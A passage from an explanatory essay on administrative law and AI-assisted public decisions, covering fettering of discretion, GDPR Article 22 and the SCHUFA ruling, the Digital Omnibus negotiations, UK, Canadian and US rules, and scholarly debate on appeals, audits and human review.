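The second is the rule against fettering discretion. When Parliament gives an authority a choice, the authority may adopt a policy about how it will usually choose, but it must not apply the policy so rigidly that it stops choosing. The classic English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The ministry gave investment grants but refused them for any item costing less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent millions on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted that a department with a great many applications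 could have such a rule, provided it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

A cut-off score is a policy of this kind. A city with discretion to help tenants in hardship may lawfully use 0.50 as its starting point, but its officials may not refuse everyone above 0.50 whatever they are told. The rule suits learned models well because a model can take account only of the data it receives, and an applicant with something new to say is usually offering a fact missing from that data. But a breach is hard to prove, because nobody can tell from one refusal that officials never depart from the score. Proof requires figures from many cases, which the city holds. The rule also does not apply to a benefit with fixed conditions, where officials have no discretion to fetter.

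Germany deals with the problem earlier, by limiting which decisions can be automated. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to automate a decision fully only where the law leaves it no discretion and no margin of appreciation (room to judge how a vague legal term applies). A program may therefore work out a fixed fee, but it may not decide by itself whether a new business would harm the public interest. De Bellis reports that Estonia similarly allows authorities to automate a decision only if a computer can verify the criteria.

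Section 35a classifies decisions by the type of legal power, regardless of the software used. If a housing allowance had fixed conditions, the section would not prevent the use of a learned model to guess whether an applicant meets them, even though the guess could be wrong. German law has another defence, at least when the state demands money. In one of De Bellis's hypothetical cases, a tax office sends a taxpayer an extra bill, and its only explanation is that an algorithm flagged possible fraud. In Germany the bill could be annulled for lack of evidence.

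### One refused licence in five legal systems

The kiosk case from the previous section shows how these rules work together. A local authority follows an AI program's negative opinion and refuses Ms Tramp a licence with almost no explanation. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) set out the Austrian and Chinese answers, and experts on nine other legal systems contributed theirs. Ms Tramp could challenge the refusal in almost all of these systems, which supports the second position, but the remedy she would get if she won varies a great deal.

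Austria gives the applicant the most protection. The refusal is unlawful because it lacks adequate reasons, and the administrative court assesses her application itself and gives its own reasons instead of sending the case back. It does this whether or not the authority used an algorithm.

In Germany the refusal breaches section 35a, because the program weighed competing factors and so exercised discretion reserved for officials. The German experts reach this result by treating the refusal as fully automated, although an authority formally issued it. If an official had really considered the application, the case would depend on the duty to give reasons instead. Ms Tramp must also show that she is entitled to the licence, and the court will uphold the refusal if the authority has compelling legal grounds for it. If granting the licence is the only lawful outcome, the court will grant it.

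Under Dutch law, Ms Tramp must first object to the authority and then go to court. The authority has to disclose the data and assumptions specific to her case without being asked, but she must request more general data herself, in good time and as precisely as she can. The authority may also repair its reasoning during the proceedings. If it does, the court would probably annul the refusal but let its legal consequences stand, so she would win her case but still be unable to open her kiosk.

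The British expert, Gordon Anthony, assumes Ms Tramp would need judicial review and calls it "a very difficult case". On the orthodox approach, an authority can clarify its original reasons in court but cannot replace them. The authority here gave almost none, so it would lose. A more pragmatic judge might let it explain how the program balanced the factors, perhaps partly in private, without Ms Tramp. The American experts also think officials could not make up for the missing reasons by giving their own at trial. They expect her to learn little about the program if a private company made it, and to get documentation or a general explanation, at best, if the government did.

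These are lawyers' predictions about an invented case, and the British and American ones are openly tentative. The facts also favour Ms Tramp, because few authorities with a legal department would give so little explanation. A refusal with two paragraphs of competent reasons, written after the official had seen the program's opinion, would be much harder to challenge in all five countries.

### When a lawful decision is wrong

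The obvious problem with relying on judicial review is that lawful reasoning can produce wrong results. Suppose the city refuses 1,000 applicants a year based on its model, and 200 of them are eligible. The city knows this from its tests and has explained why it accepts that number. A judge may think 200 is far too many, but in England the question is whether a reasonable authority could accept it. If one could, the 200 are in the same legal position as the other 800 unless they can find a particular flaw, such as a wrong fact or a group on which the city never tested the model.

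The claimant has to find the flaw, and she may not know that a model was involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the law as "patchy and confused" and warned that gaps would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. The committee wants a dedicated AI Act and a new regulator. Its inquiry covered private companies as well as the state, so its criticism is not only of administrative law, but its point that people often do not know AI has affected them applies to both. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has also taken on a project about automated decisions in the public sector, according to Local Government Lawyer.

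Defenders can fairly say that this burden comes partly from English and American procedure. German administrative courts investigate the facts themselves and may rule against an authority that will not disclose relevant information. Even in England, the burden is lighter than it looks once a case is under way. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision under *Tameside* if they cannot explain the source or quality of key inputs.

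The defenders' better reply is that judicial review is meant to be a last resort. Someone refused a benefit can often appeal to a tribunal instead, without having to find anything wrong with the model. If she uses her tenancy agreement to show that the arrears are not hers, the score no longer matters. Many countries also require the authority to reconsider its decision before anyone goes to court. De Bellis finds such a stage for tax decisions in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and notes that Dutch scholars see it as a way of catching automated errors early. Where there is no appeal, defenders want the legislature to create one for everybody. If only people refused because of a score could appeal, a tenant wrongly refused by an official would have fewer rights than they do.

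But an appeal has the same limit as the hearings Citron criticised, because it can correct the facts in one tenant's case without anyone examining the system. Judicial review can extend to the model, but only if the tenant finds out what is wrong with it. If she takes the easier route of an appeal and wins, the city pays her, but its database still links her address to the old arrears, and the next tenant to apply from that flat gets the same score.

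## The case for accurate systems and collective control over individual challenge

Supporters of the third position start from that next tenant. The city could correct its database once and help everyone who moves into a flat linked to someone else's debts, including people who would never have appealed. Supporters think a state should put most of its effort into such corrections rather than into individual challenges. Some care most about accuracy and think that appeals to human officials can make a good system worse. Others care most about power and think individual rights leave the agency free to make the choices that matter, such as whether to use a model at all.

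### Whether appeals reduce errors

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells a story that seems to call for a right to human review. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came out only because one person took the trouble to look into it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq finds no general justification for a right like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. Because people design and train every model, he takes such a right to mean that a person reviews the result afterwards. He limits his argument to decisions that agencies make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail, and excludes ethical judgements, for which he thinks models are unfit.

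Huq argues that the law treats a process as accurate if it keeps errors low enough overall. Criminal courts, for example, convict people when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, accepting that they will sometimes convict an innocent person. He therefore thinks the main question about Taylor is whether the agency used a flawed system on her, and that the error in her case does not settle this.

He also doubts that human review would reduce the number of errors. In the earlier example, the city refuses 1,000 applicants each year, 200 of them wrongly. Of those 200, 40 appeal, as do 120 of the 800 the city rightly refused. If officials grant three-quarters of the good appeals and a quarter of the bad ones, they correct 30 mistakes and make 30 new ones, so the city pays for 160 reviews and has as many errors as before.

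Huq expects money, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. In a later essay for the magazine Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents objecting to low grades that their children deserved. If flawed officials raise those grades, the total number of errors goes up.

But this count treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm, those 160 reviews did a lot of good. Huq could reply that a city with this view should raise its cut-off to 0.75, which would spare more eligible people from refusal without any appeals. That is a fair reply for most applicants, but it doesn't help someone whose record is wrong, because the same false arrears might have given her a score of 0.80, still above the new cut-off.

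Huq's evidence that human discretion can do harm comes mainly from American criminal justice. Federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. This evidence is suggestive, but a judge who departs from a guideline for a good reason also adds to the differences, so the figures do not measure how many sentences were wrong.

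Huq would rather repair the system by improving the data for everyone when a model lacks a relevant fact. He worries that correcting one case at a time helps the agency put off doing so. Suppose that 60 of the city's 200 wrongful refusals come from previous tenants' arrears. Removing those arrears from the records would correct all 60 mistakes, twice as many as the appeals did, without creating new ones.

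He tentatively suggests that people might have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the model must not rely on flawed training data and must meet usual industry standards. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, and the city's model may already be calibrated in their sense even though it refuses many eligible people. The right would do little for the applicant unless someone also decided how many wrongful refusals are too many.

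### Using AI to explain refusals

Huq wrote before language models were good enough to explain a refusal. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, updates the argument from accuracy but keeps appeals. He describes American administrative law as a series of bargains, beginning with the regulation of railways in the 1880s. Each time, government took on technical work that judges could not easily check, so courts checked its procedures instead. Procedures accumulated, and government became slower and harder to understand. Caputo thinks AI could make government both more capable and easier to check.

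He is most hopeful about benefits claims and licences, where officials match facts to fairly definite criteria. An AI system could pick out cases that need a closer look, point to evidence an official had missed, and show where an office had treated similar people differently. Errors would also be easier to correct. If one of a thousand officials is biased, winning an appeal against her may not change even her own later decisions, but a court-ordered change to a shared system affects every case it handles. A fault in that system also affects every case until somebody notices it.

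A language model could also replace the form letter. In Caputo's example, the agency tells a disability claimant that her medical evidence did not show she was unable to do sedentary work, names the jobs still open to her, and says what evidence she would need to win an appeal. The same tool could explain deadlines and procedures to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

To catch letters whose reasons had nothing to do with the refusal, Caputo would check every citation against the case file and test the stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. If the housing letter blames arrears, the city could run the same application without them and see whether the score falls below 0.50. That seems a good test, at least when one factor is decisive. This is a proposed design, though, and Caputo warns that it will only add another layer of procedure if the cost of auditing AI systems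 rises as fast as their complexity.

### Who has to do the work

The argument about power starts with what people must do to use a right. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, studied the hope that the GDPR would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They feared that this hope would nurture a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information and everyone assumes it protects them.

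Even with an explanation, the housing applicant must find the flaw and bring the challenge herself, against a city that has the data, the staff and the lawyers. Welfare agencies mostly make decisions about people who are short of time, money and expert help, so the people who most need the right have the most trouble using it. In a 2018 sequel, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale call the result an "illusion of remedy" and ask whether people need a right to better decisions instead.

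Some harms also don't show up in any one case. Edwards (2019) asked in a seminar whether individual remedies suit problems that affect particular groups or society as a whole. If the city's model refuses people from one district slightly too often, each refusal may look reasonable, and no applicant has the figures to show otherwise.

Edwards and Veale looked for better tools elsewhere in the GDPR: designing systems with privacy in mind, assessing their impact, and certifying them. Their list also includes the individual rights to have personal data deleted and to move it to another service.

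*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that set out a role for people in government decisions made with algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials have discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches is reliable, because most experiments find that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Another weakness of a right to ask for human review is that people can use it only after the decision has harmed them.

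Green's larger complaint is that the human reviewer makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score can never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use.

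The reviewer can also take the blame for a system's mistake. Detroit police arrested a Black man because face recognition software had misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective and a commanding officer were disciplined, but the people who had chosen the software kept it.

### Testing, registers and inspectors

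Green would make an agency justify a system before using it. His test has two stages, and in the first the agency writes a report that answers these questions:

1. Is this a use that nobody should allow, however accurate the system is? Green puts police face recognition in this group.
2. How much does the decision depend on judging individual circumstances, and has the agency shown that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection? The higher the stakes, the stronger the evidence must be.
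3. If officials will work with the algorithm, do experiments show that they decide better with it than without it? Green would test members of the public first and then the officials themselves.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and must approve the system before the agency may use it. Green bases this on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. If the housing allowance has fixed conditions and the model passes its tests, Green would let the city rely mainly on the model. If the city has not tested the model properly, Green would have officials decide without it, unless research shows that it helps them.

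Caputo concentrates on what happens once a system is in use. An agency would keep a file on each important system, recording its purpose, its data, its error rates for different groups, its known weaknesses, every significant change and the name of the person responsible. The agency's own auditors would check the file, as would outsiders such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A central office would examine the systems with the greatest effect on people. If the agency had passed its audits, a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable, and a challenger would have to point to a specific flaw.

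Inspectors can use public registers to decide where to start. The American inventory marks 445 of its 3,611 uses as high-impact, or about one in eight. But a register helps only with the systems it lists, and the British one has no entry for the asylum tools.

An inspector checking the housing model might pick 500 refusals at random and investigate each from scratch. If 100 of the applicants were eligible, the wrongful refusal rate is about 20%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. If 30 of those 100 had moved into flats with old debts, she has found a fault that none of the 30 could have shown to be widespread by challenging their own refusal alone.

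Accuracy and public control can conflict. Huq mentions that Flint, Michigan, used a highly effective model to find defective water pipes but dropped it under pressure from residents. The city went back to having people decide where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes. Under Green's test, residents could make the same choice with the evidence in front of them. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy will think the residents chose badly, while someone who cares mainly about democratic control will think they were entitled to make that choice. The Flint case does favour Green on one point, which is that an accurate model can still fail if the people it serves do not trust it.

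### Replies from those who want individual challenge

The applicant can object that she cannot learn anything about her own case from an average. Huq answers that every system makes mistakes and the law tolerates some of them. This answer is weaker than it looks, because accepting in advance that some errors will happen does not commit anyone to leaving a known error uncorrected. Criminal courts accept a risk of convicting the innocent, but they also let a convicted person appeal and argue about her own trial.

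Huq also argues that when the law has a closed list of conditions, new facts from the applicant will rarely matter. But an applicant may instead be saying that a fact already on the list is false, as with the arrears. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of a decision about a person, because it leaves out whatever can't be counted. They accept, however, that people often review algorithmic outputs badly, so their objection to the model does not show that an appeal would work.

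A second reply is that inspectors need complaints to find mistakes. In the example above, the city's files record 60 successful appeals, so an inspector who relied on them would think that 6% of the refusals were wrong. The true figure is 20%, and the files list the other 170 eligible people as correctly refused. Without appeals, the files would show no mistakes. If the city retrained its model on its files, the model would learn that people like the 170 are ineligible.

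Investigating a random sample from scratch avoids this, but it can miss rare faults. If a fault causes 4 refusals in 1,000, a sample of 500 will contain about 2 of them, too few to show a pattern. One well-documented complaint could reveal the fault. Inspectors can also learn from complaints which questions to ask, and people wrongly issued debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme were complaining long before the government ended it. Huq concedes that individual review may help to diagnose faults in a system.

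The last reply is that the city might owe the applicant a hearing even if the refusal would stand. Huq responds that human officials are not always respectful. Having a stranger go through your failings can be humiliating, and the stranger may dislike you, so some people may prefer a machine. That is a good reason to let people choose, but not to refuse a hearing to someone who wants one. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan has a deeper argument, that the law can claim citizens' loyalty only if it treats them as responsible equals who may take part in decisions about them. Huq does not find this compelling, but he admits he may not have a complete response.

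Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues more practically that people judge an authority by whether they can follow its reasons and have its decisions reviewed, as well as by its results. Social media let far more people publish, but users still questioned what right a few companies had to set the rules. Governments that want people to accept their decisions therefore have a reason to offer hearings. This doesn't show that any particular person is entitled to a hearing, which Allan's argument would establish.

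### Where the three positions fit together

Much of this dispute is about which remedy should be the main one, and a state can adopt more than one. Citron, who defends hearings, and Coglianese, who thinks ordinary administrative law is adequate, both expect agencies to check their software, so neither has much reason to oppose registers, independent inspectors or testing before use. Green's test would also help applicants in court, because a city that had to write down its evidence could not easily hide how little it had.

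Inspectors and applicants know different things, which suggests dividing the work between them. Inspectors can find a bad cut-off, or a group that the model treats badly, while an applicant can point out that a debt is not hers. Abiri connects the two by asking for remedies that correct both the individual result and the rule behind it. If the tenant won her appeal, the city would pay her, correct the record for her flat and look for others it had refused for the same reason. Huq could accept most of this, since his essay for Psyche supports a right of appeal aimed at the tool.

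Caputo's presumption in favour of audited systems is harder to reconcile with the rest. It spares judges from ruling on engineering questions outside their expertise, but it could leave the applicant worse off than she is now if a court treated a good audit as evidence that she was rightly refused. The presumption does less harm if it covers only the quality of the model, because she could then win by showing her tenancy agreement, without disputing the audit.

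Green would let a council reject an accurate system, whereas Coglianese thinks it would be arbitrary for an agency to refuse a tool proven better than people. A legislature could settle that disagreement by deciding who has the final say. It would be harder to settle what the city owes an applicant whose arrears really are her own and whose score is right. Huq thinks the city owes her a good model, while Allan thinks someone must still hear her out before turning her down.

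## When an output counts as a decision a person can challenge

A court will ask whether the housing applicant has anything to challenge before it considers what the city owes her. Her case produced a score of 0.62, an internal recommendation and a letter, and she received no rent money. Legal systems disagree about which of these counts as a decision. Special rules on automated decisions all start by defining what they cover. People who fall outside the definition can rely only on ordinary administrative law, however much the software influenced their case.

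### Article 22 clause by clause

The best-known definition is in Article 22 of the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea beyond the courts, and the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, adopted it.

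Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right covers decisions made by simple rules as well as by learned models. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 give the example of a speeding fine issued purely on camera evidence. They also treat the denial of a housing benefit as a legal effect, so if the city's system sends the refusal letter by itself, the right covers the applicant.

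"Similarly significant" is harder to define. The test in the guidelines is whether an effect lasts or substantially changes a person's circumstances or choices. A one-day delay to a Universal Credit advance probably falls short. Whether a failed One Login face check qualifies could depend on the user, since someone who can walk to a post office loses an afternoon, while someone who cannot leave the house may lose the service.

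Most disputes are about the word "solely". The guidelines require the human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Article 22 still covers the city's decision if an official signs whatever the system recommends, but not if she reads the file, thinks about it for ten minutes and agrees with the score, even if the score persuaded her.

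Lawyers also argued about whether the word "right" means that people have to invoke the article's protection. If they do, the city may automate its refusals until somebody objects, and most applicants never will. If the article is a prohibition, the city needs a justification before it automates any refusals. The data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2023.

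Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank can usually rely on the contract or on consent, but a public authority rarely can, because a benefit is not a contract and another part of the GDPR states that consent is unlikely to be free when a public authority asks for it. In practice, a city that wants to automate its refusals needs a law authorising this.

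Article 22(3) applies only to decisions based on a contract or on consent. It requires safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person have a human step in, put her side of the case and contest the result. If software refuses someone a credit card, she has an express right to contest the refusal, but if it refuses her rent money under an authorising law, she gets whatever "suitable measures" that law contains. This is the wrong way round if the state owes people more because they cannot take their business elsewhere. The difference probably exists because national law already let people appeal against public authorities, and the EU generally leaves such procedures to its members.

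Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, goes further and calls for suitable safeguards "in any case", including human intervention, an explanation of the decision and the right to challenge it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding by themselves. In its 2023 judgment, however, the Court of Justice drew on this recital to describe what an authorising law must contain, and it included the right to contest. A claimant whose national law left out that right would therefore have a good argument, but she would have to make it in court, whereas the credit card applicant could cite the article.

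National laws have filled the gap in different ways. France allows fully automated administrative decisions, but its Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that people must be able to bring an administrative appeal and that the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. It also barred authorities from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control, because nobody could then explain in detail how a person's case was handled. German procedure law requires an authority that uses automated systems to consider significant facts that the person supplies and the system would have missed. This is close to what the housing applicant needs, since the information about the previous tenant is such a fact.

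Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Automated decisions may use such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. An authority that automated disability benefits would almost certainly have to follow this rule.

### When a score is already a decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the company what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took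 no action against the company, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the bank would have to give OQ an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it.

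If the city bought its score of 0.62 from an outside company and refused everyone above 0.50, the judgment would fit quite well. The Court referred to contracts, and a housing allowance is not one. But Article 22's definition of a decision does not mention contracts, and the same gap in protection would open if a city could pass on a secret score that it could not explain. A court would therefore probably extend the ruling to housing allowances.

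In the example, though, the city calculates the score itself. The gap the Court described does not arise, because a single authority has both the data and the duty. The applicant can argue that the official's signature was a token one. The "draws strongly" and "token review" tests apply to different situations, but they rely on much the same evidence, which is how often officials depart from the score.

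How often officials must agree with a score before it counts as the decision depends on how accurate the model is. In the earlier example, the city refused 1,000 people a year based on the model's scores, and 200 of them were eligible. Suppose an official now has to review each of those 1,000 cases before the refusal letter goes out. Officials who investigated properly would pay about 200 people and agree with the score 80% of the time. If they pay only 10, they agree with it 99% of the time and miss at least 190 of the 200 mistakes, which is strong evidence that the score determines the outcome. But if the model were much better, and only 10 of the 1,000 were eligible, careful officials would also agree with it 99% of the time. A high agreement rate therefore proves little without the model's error rate, and the applicant has neither figure, though the city has both.

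The judgment still leaves a large group without protection. DWP hides the risk rating from the employee who reviews a Universal Credit advance, so the employee cannot draw on it. And many officials treat a score as one consideration among several. If the score changes the result in one case out of five, nobody would say that the officials draw strongly on it, so Article 22 does not protect the people affected.

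### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package of amendments to EU data law called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the same three exceptions applied. It also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

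AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. That description seems too strong, because "only where" still forbids everything outside the exceptions. A court might read the exceptions more generously if they no longer qualified a right, but the list of exceptions would stay the same. The change to the contract exception is more substantial. A lender could hardly claim that full automation is necessary when a clerk could do the job, and the new wording would stop people from objecting on that ground.

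The Commission's draft also seems to contain a mistake that would have mattered more than either change. It replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a single one and left the rest alone. But the right to contest, which is the part of the article people most need, applies to the cases in "points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2", and there would no longer have been a paragraph 2 with those points. A sensible court would have worked out what the legislators meant.

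The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, dated 20 February 2026, deleted the whole amendment. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and urged governments to reject any attempt to reopen the issue.

They reopened it within three months, when the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, brought the amendment back in a milder form. It restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions and repaired the reference in the clause on contesting. Its preamble kept the Commission's point about contracts, as did a June draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which explains that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. Where several automated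 methods are equally effective, the organisation should use the less intrusive one.

The June draft of the Digital Omnibus dropped off the agenda of a meeting of member states' ambassadors because too few governments supported it (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). Ireland then took over the negotiations, failed to get a text adopted on 7 October and succeeded on 21 October. In White's summary of the adopted text, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the listed changes to the GDPR concern the definition of personal data, AI training and biometric checks. Article 22 is not among them, which suggests that governments did not agree on any major change to it.

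Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until it has its own position. Its committees have had a draft report since June, and the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The existing Article 22 will therefore remain the law for some time.

For people in dispute with a public authority, the negotiations matter less than their length suggests. The exception for decisions authorised by law has the same wording in the Commission's version and the Council's May draft. The May draft rewrote the clause on contesting decisions but still applied it only to those based on contracts or consent, so the governments had a chance to extend it to decisions authorised by law and did not.

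Another part of the package could affect the housing applicant more. She can ask the city for a copy of her data, which Rijo notes is how most people discover that software made a decision about them. Authorities can already refuse excessive requests. In May the Council of the EU proposed letting them also refuse requests made with an abusive intention, such as a "deliberate intention to adversely affect and burden public authorities". The authority would have to prove the intention, but if a tenants' association helped 500 people send requests in the same week to find out how the model treats them, the city could question the association's motives before handing over any data.

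### British, Canadian and American definitions

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The old rule generally prohibited significant decisions of this kind. Organisations may now make them if they provide safeguards, and Article 22B keeps a similar restriction only for sensitive data.

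This is probably a loss for customers of private companies, as critics tend to describe it, but the result is more mixed for people dealing with the state. Article 22C requires the organisation, whatever the legal basis, to inform the person about the decision, let her make representations, give her human intervention and enable her to contest the result. A British housing applicant refused by an automated system can therefore cite an express right to contest, whereas an applicant elsewhere in Europe may have to argue from a recital. Under the previous British rules, people had a month to ask for reconsideration when the decision rested on a legal authorisation.

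The weak point is Article 22D, which lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. If a minister specified that a trained official's glance at a summary was enough, many people would lose the protection of Article 22C without any amendment to it.

Canada chose a much wider definition. The Treasury Board, which sets management rules for the federal government, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions, so it applies even when an official signs off on the decision. The department must complete an impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels, and its duties grow with the level. On the two highest, a human must make the final decision. In the EU, adding that human could remove the person's rights under Article 22,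 but a Canadian department must still explain how and why it reached its decision.

The Directive requires departments to tell people about any recourse they already have, but it creates no new appeal. It is also an instruction from one part of the government to the others, so a claimant cannot enforce it as she could a statute, although a department that ignores it will have to answer to the Treasury Board.

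The American equivalent is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. M-25-21, issued in April 2025, replaced a Biden administration memo and gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. People affected should get timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency can use its existing appeals process for this, so most benefits claimants get the appeal they already had.

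The Biden memo also required agencies to notify people whom the AI had negatively affected, but the 2025 list of minimum practices does not include this requirement. People who do not know that a model was involved will not ask an official to review its output, so the omission makes the promise of human review much less useful. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the minimum practices for a particular use.

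| Rule | What triggers it | What the person gets | Who falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including a score on which others draw strongly | An express right to contest if the decision rests on contract or consent; otherwise the safeguards in the authorising law | People whose official had meaningful involvement; people with minor losses |
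| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A decision with a similar effect and no meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest, whatever the legal basis | The same groups, subject to any regulations by ministers |
| Canada's Directive | A system that makes or assists a federal administrative decision | An explanation, and information about existing recourse | People dealing with provinces or cities |
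| US memo M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a federal decision or action with a significant effect | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | People dealing with states or cities; people for whose case the output was a minor factor; uses with a waiver |

None of the rules in the table gives a person an enforceable right to contest an AI-assisted decision as such. The European and British rules create rights that a person can enforce through a regulator or a court, but these don't apply when an official is really involved in the decision. The Canadian and American rules cover AI-assisted decisions but give the person little she can enforce. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, even where a human made them, but it doesn't provide for the decision to be reconsidered.

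The housing applicant has little protection almost everywhere. The EU and UK rules cover her if the city sends its letters automatically, but not if an official reviews her file with some care. The Canadian and US rules don't cover her at all, because her dispute is with a city. American states also run Medicaid and food stamps day to day, so a federal memo does not apply to many of the eligibility systems that have caused the most trouble, including Colorado's.

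Defenders of ordinary administrative law would say this doesn't matter if she can challenge the refusal anyway, and for the refusal itself they have a good case. The special rules add most where ordinary law gives little, for example when there is no right of appeal or when the authority need not give reasons. They also create a bad incentive, because a city can add a reviewer to the process to avoid Article 22. The article gives the city no reason to care whether the reviewer catches any mistakes, so long as the involvement looks meaningful. A definition based on the output's influence, like the Canadian one, avoids this incentive, but officials would have to trace the influence of every score, summary and search result, and many of these influence almost nothing.

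### Wrong answers from a government chatbot

None of the four rules treats bad information as a decision. In October 2023 New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service and answered business owners' questions about city rules. When reporters from the news site The Markup questioned it the following March, it told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in New York. The city added warnings but kept the chatbot running. In early 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

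Suppose a landlord believed the chatbot's answer about vouchers and turned a tenant away. If the city fined him, he could contest the fine and show the inspector the answer. The tenant lost a flat because of it, but she never used the chatbot and has no city decision to challenge, so her claim is against the landlord. Only testing before the launch would have helped her, since even with a right to contest outputs, she would not have known there was an output to contest.

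A person who relies on a chatbot's wrong answer may have a weaker case than he expects. The parent in the previous sections, who missed a deadline because of a chatbot, could contest the rejection of her claim and use the chatbot's answer as evidence, but that evidence may not help her. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that bad advice from government employees did not entitle a man to benefits he was not legally eligible for.

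Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. He wanted to work overtime as a school bus driver, so he asked Navy staff how much he could earn. They described a rule that Congress had changed several years earlier and gave him an out-of-date leaflet that confirmed it. He took the extra work, exceeded the new limit and lost six months of his pension, or $3,993. He was able to contest the decision, and nobody disputed that the staff had misled him. He still lost his case, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorised them by law, and Congress had not authorised a pension for someone who earned that much.

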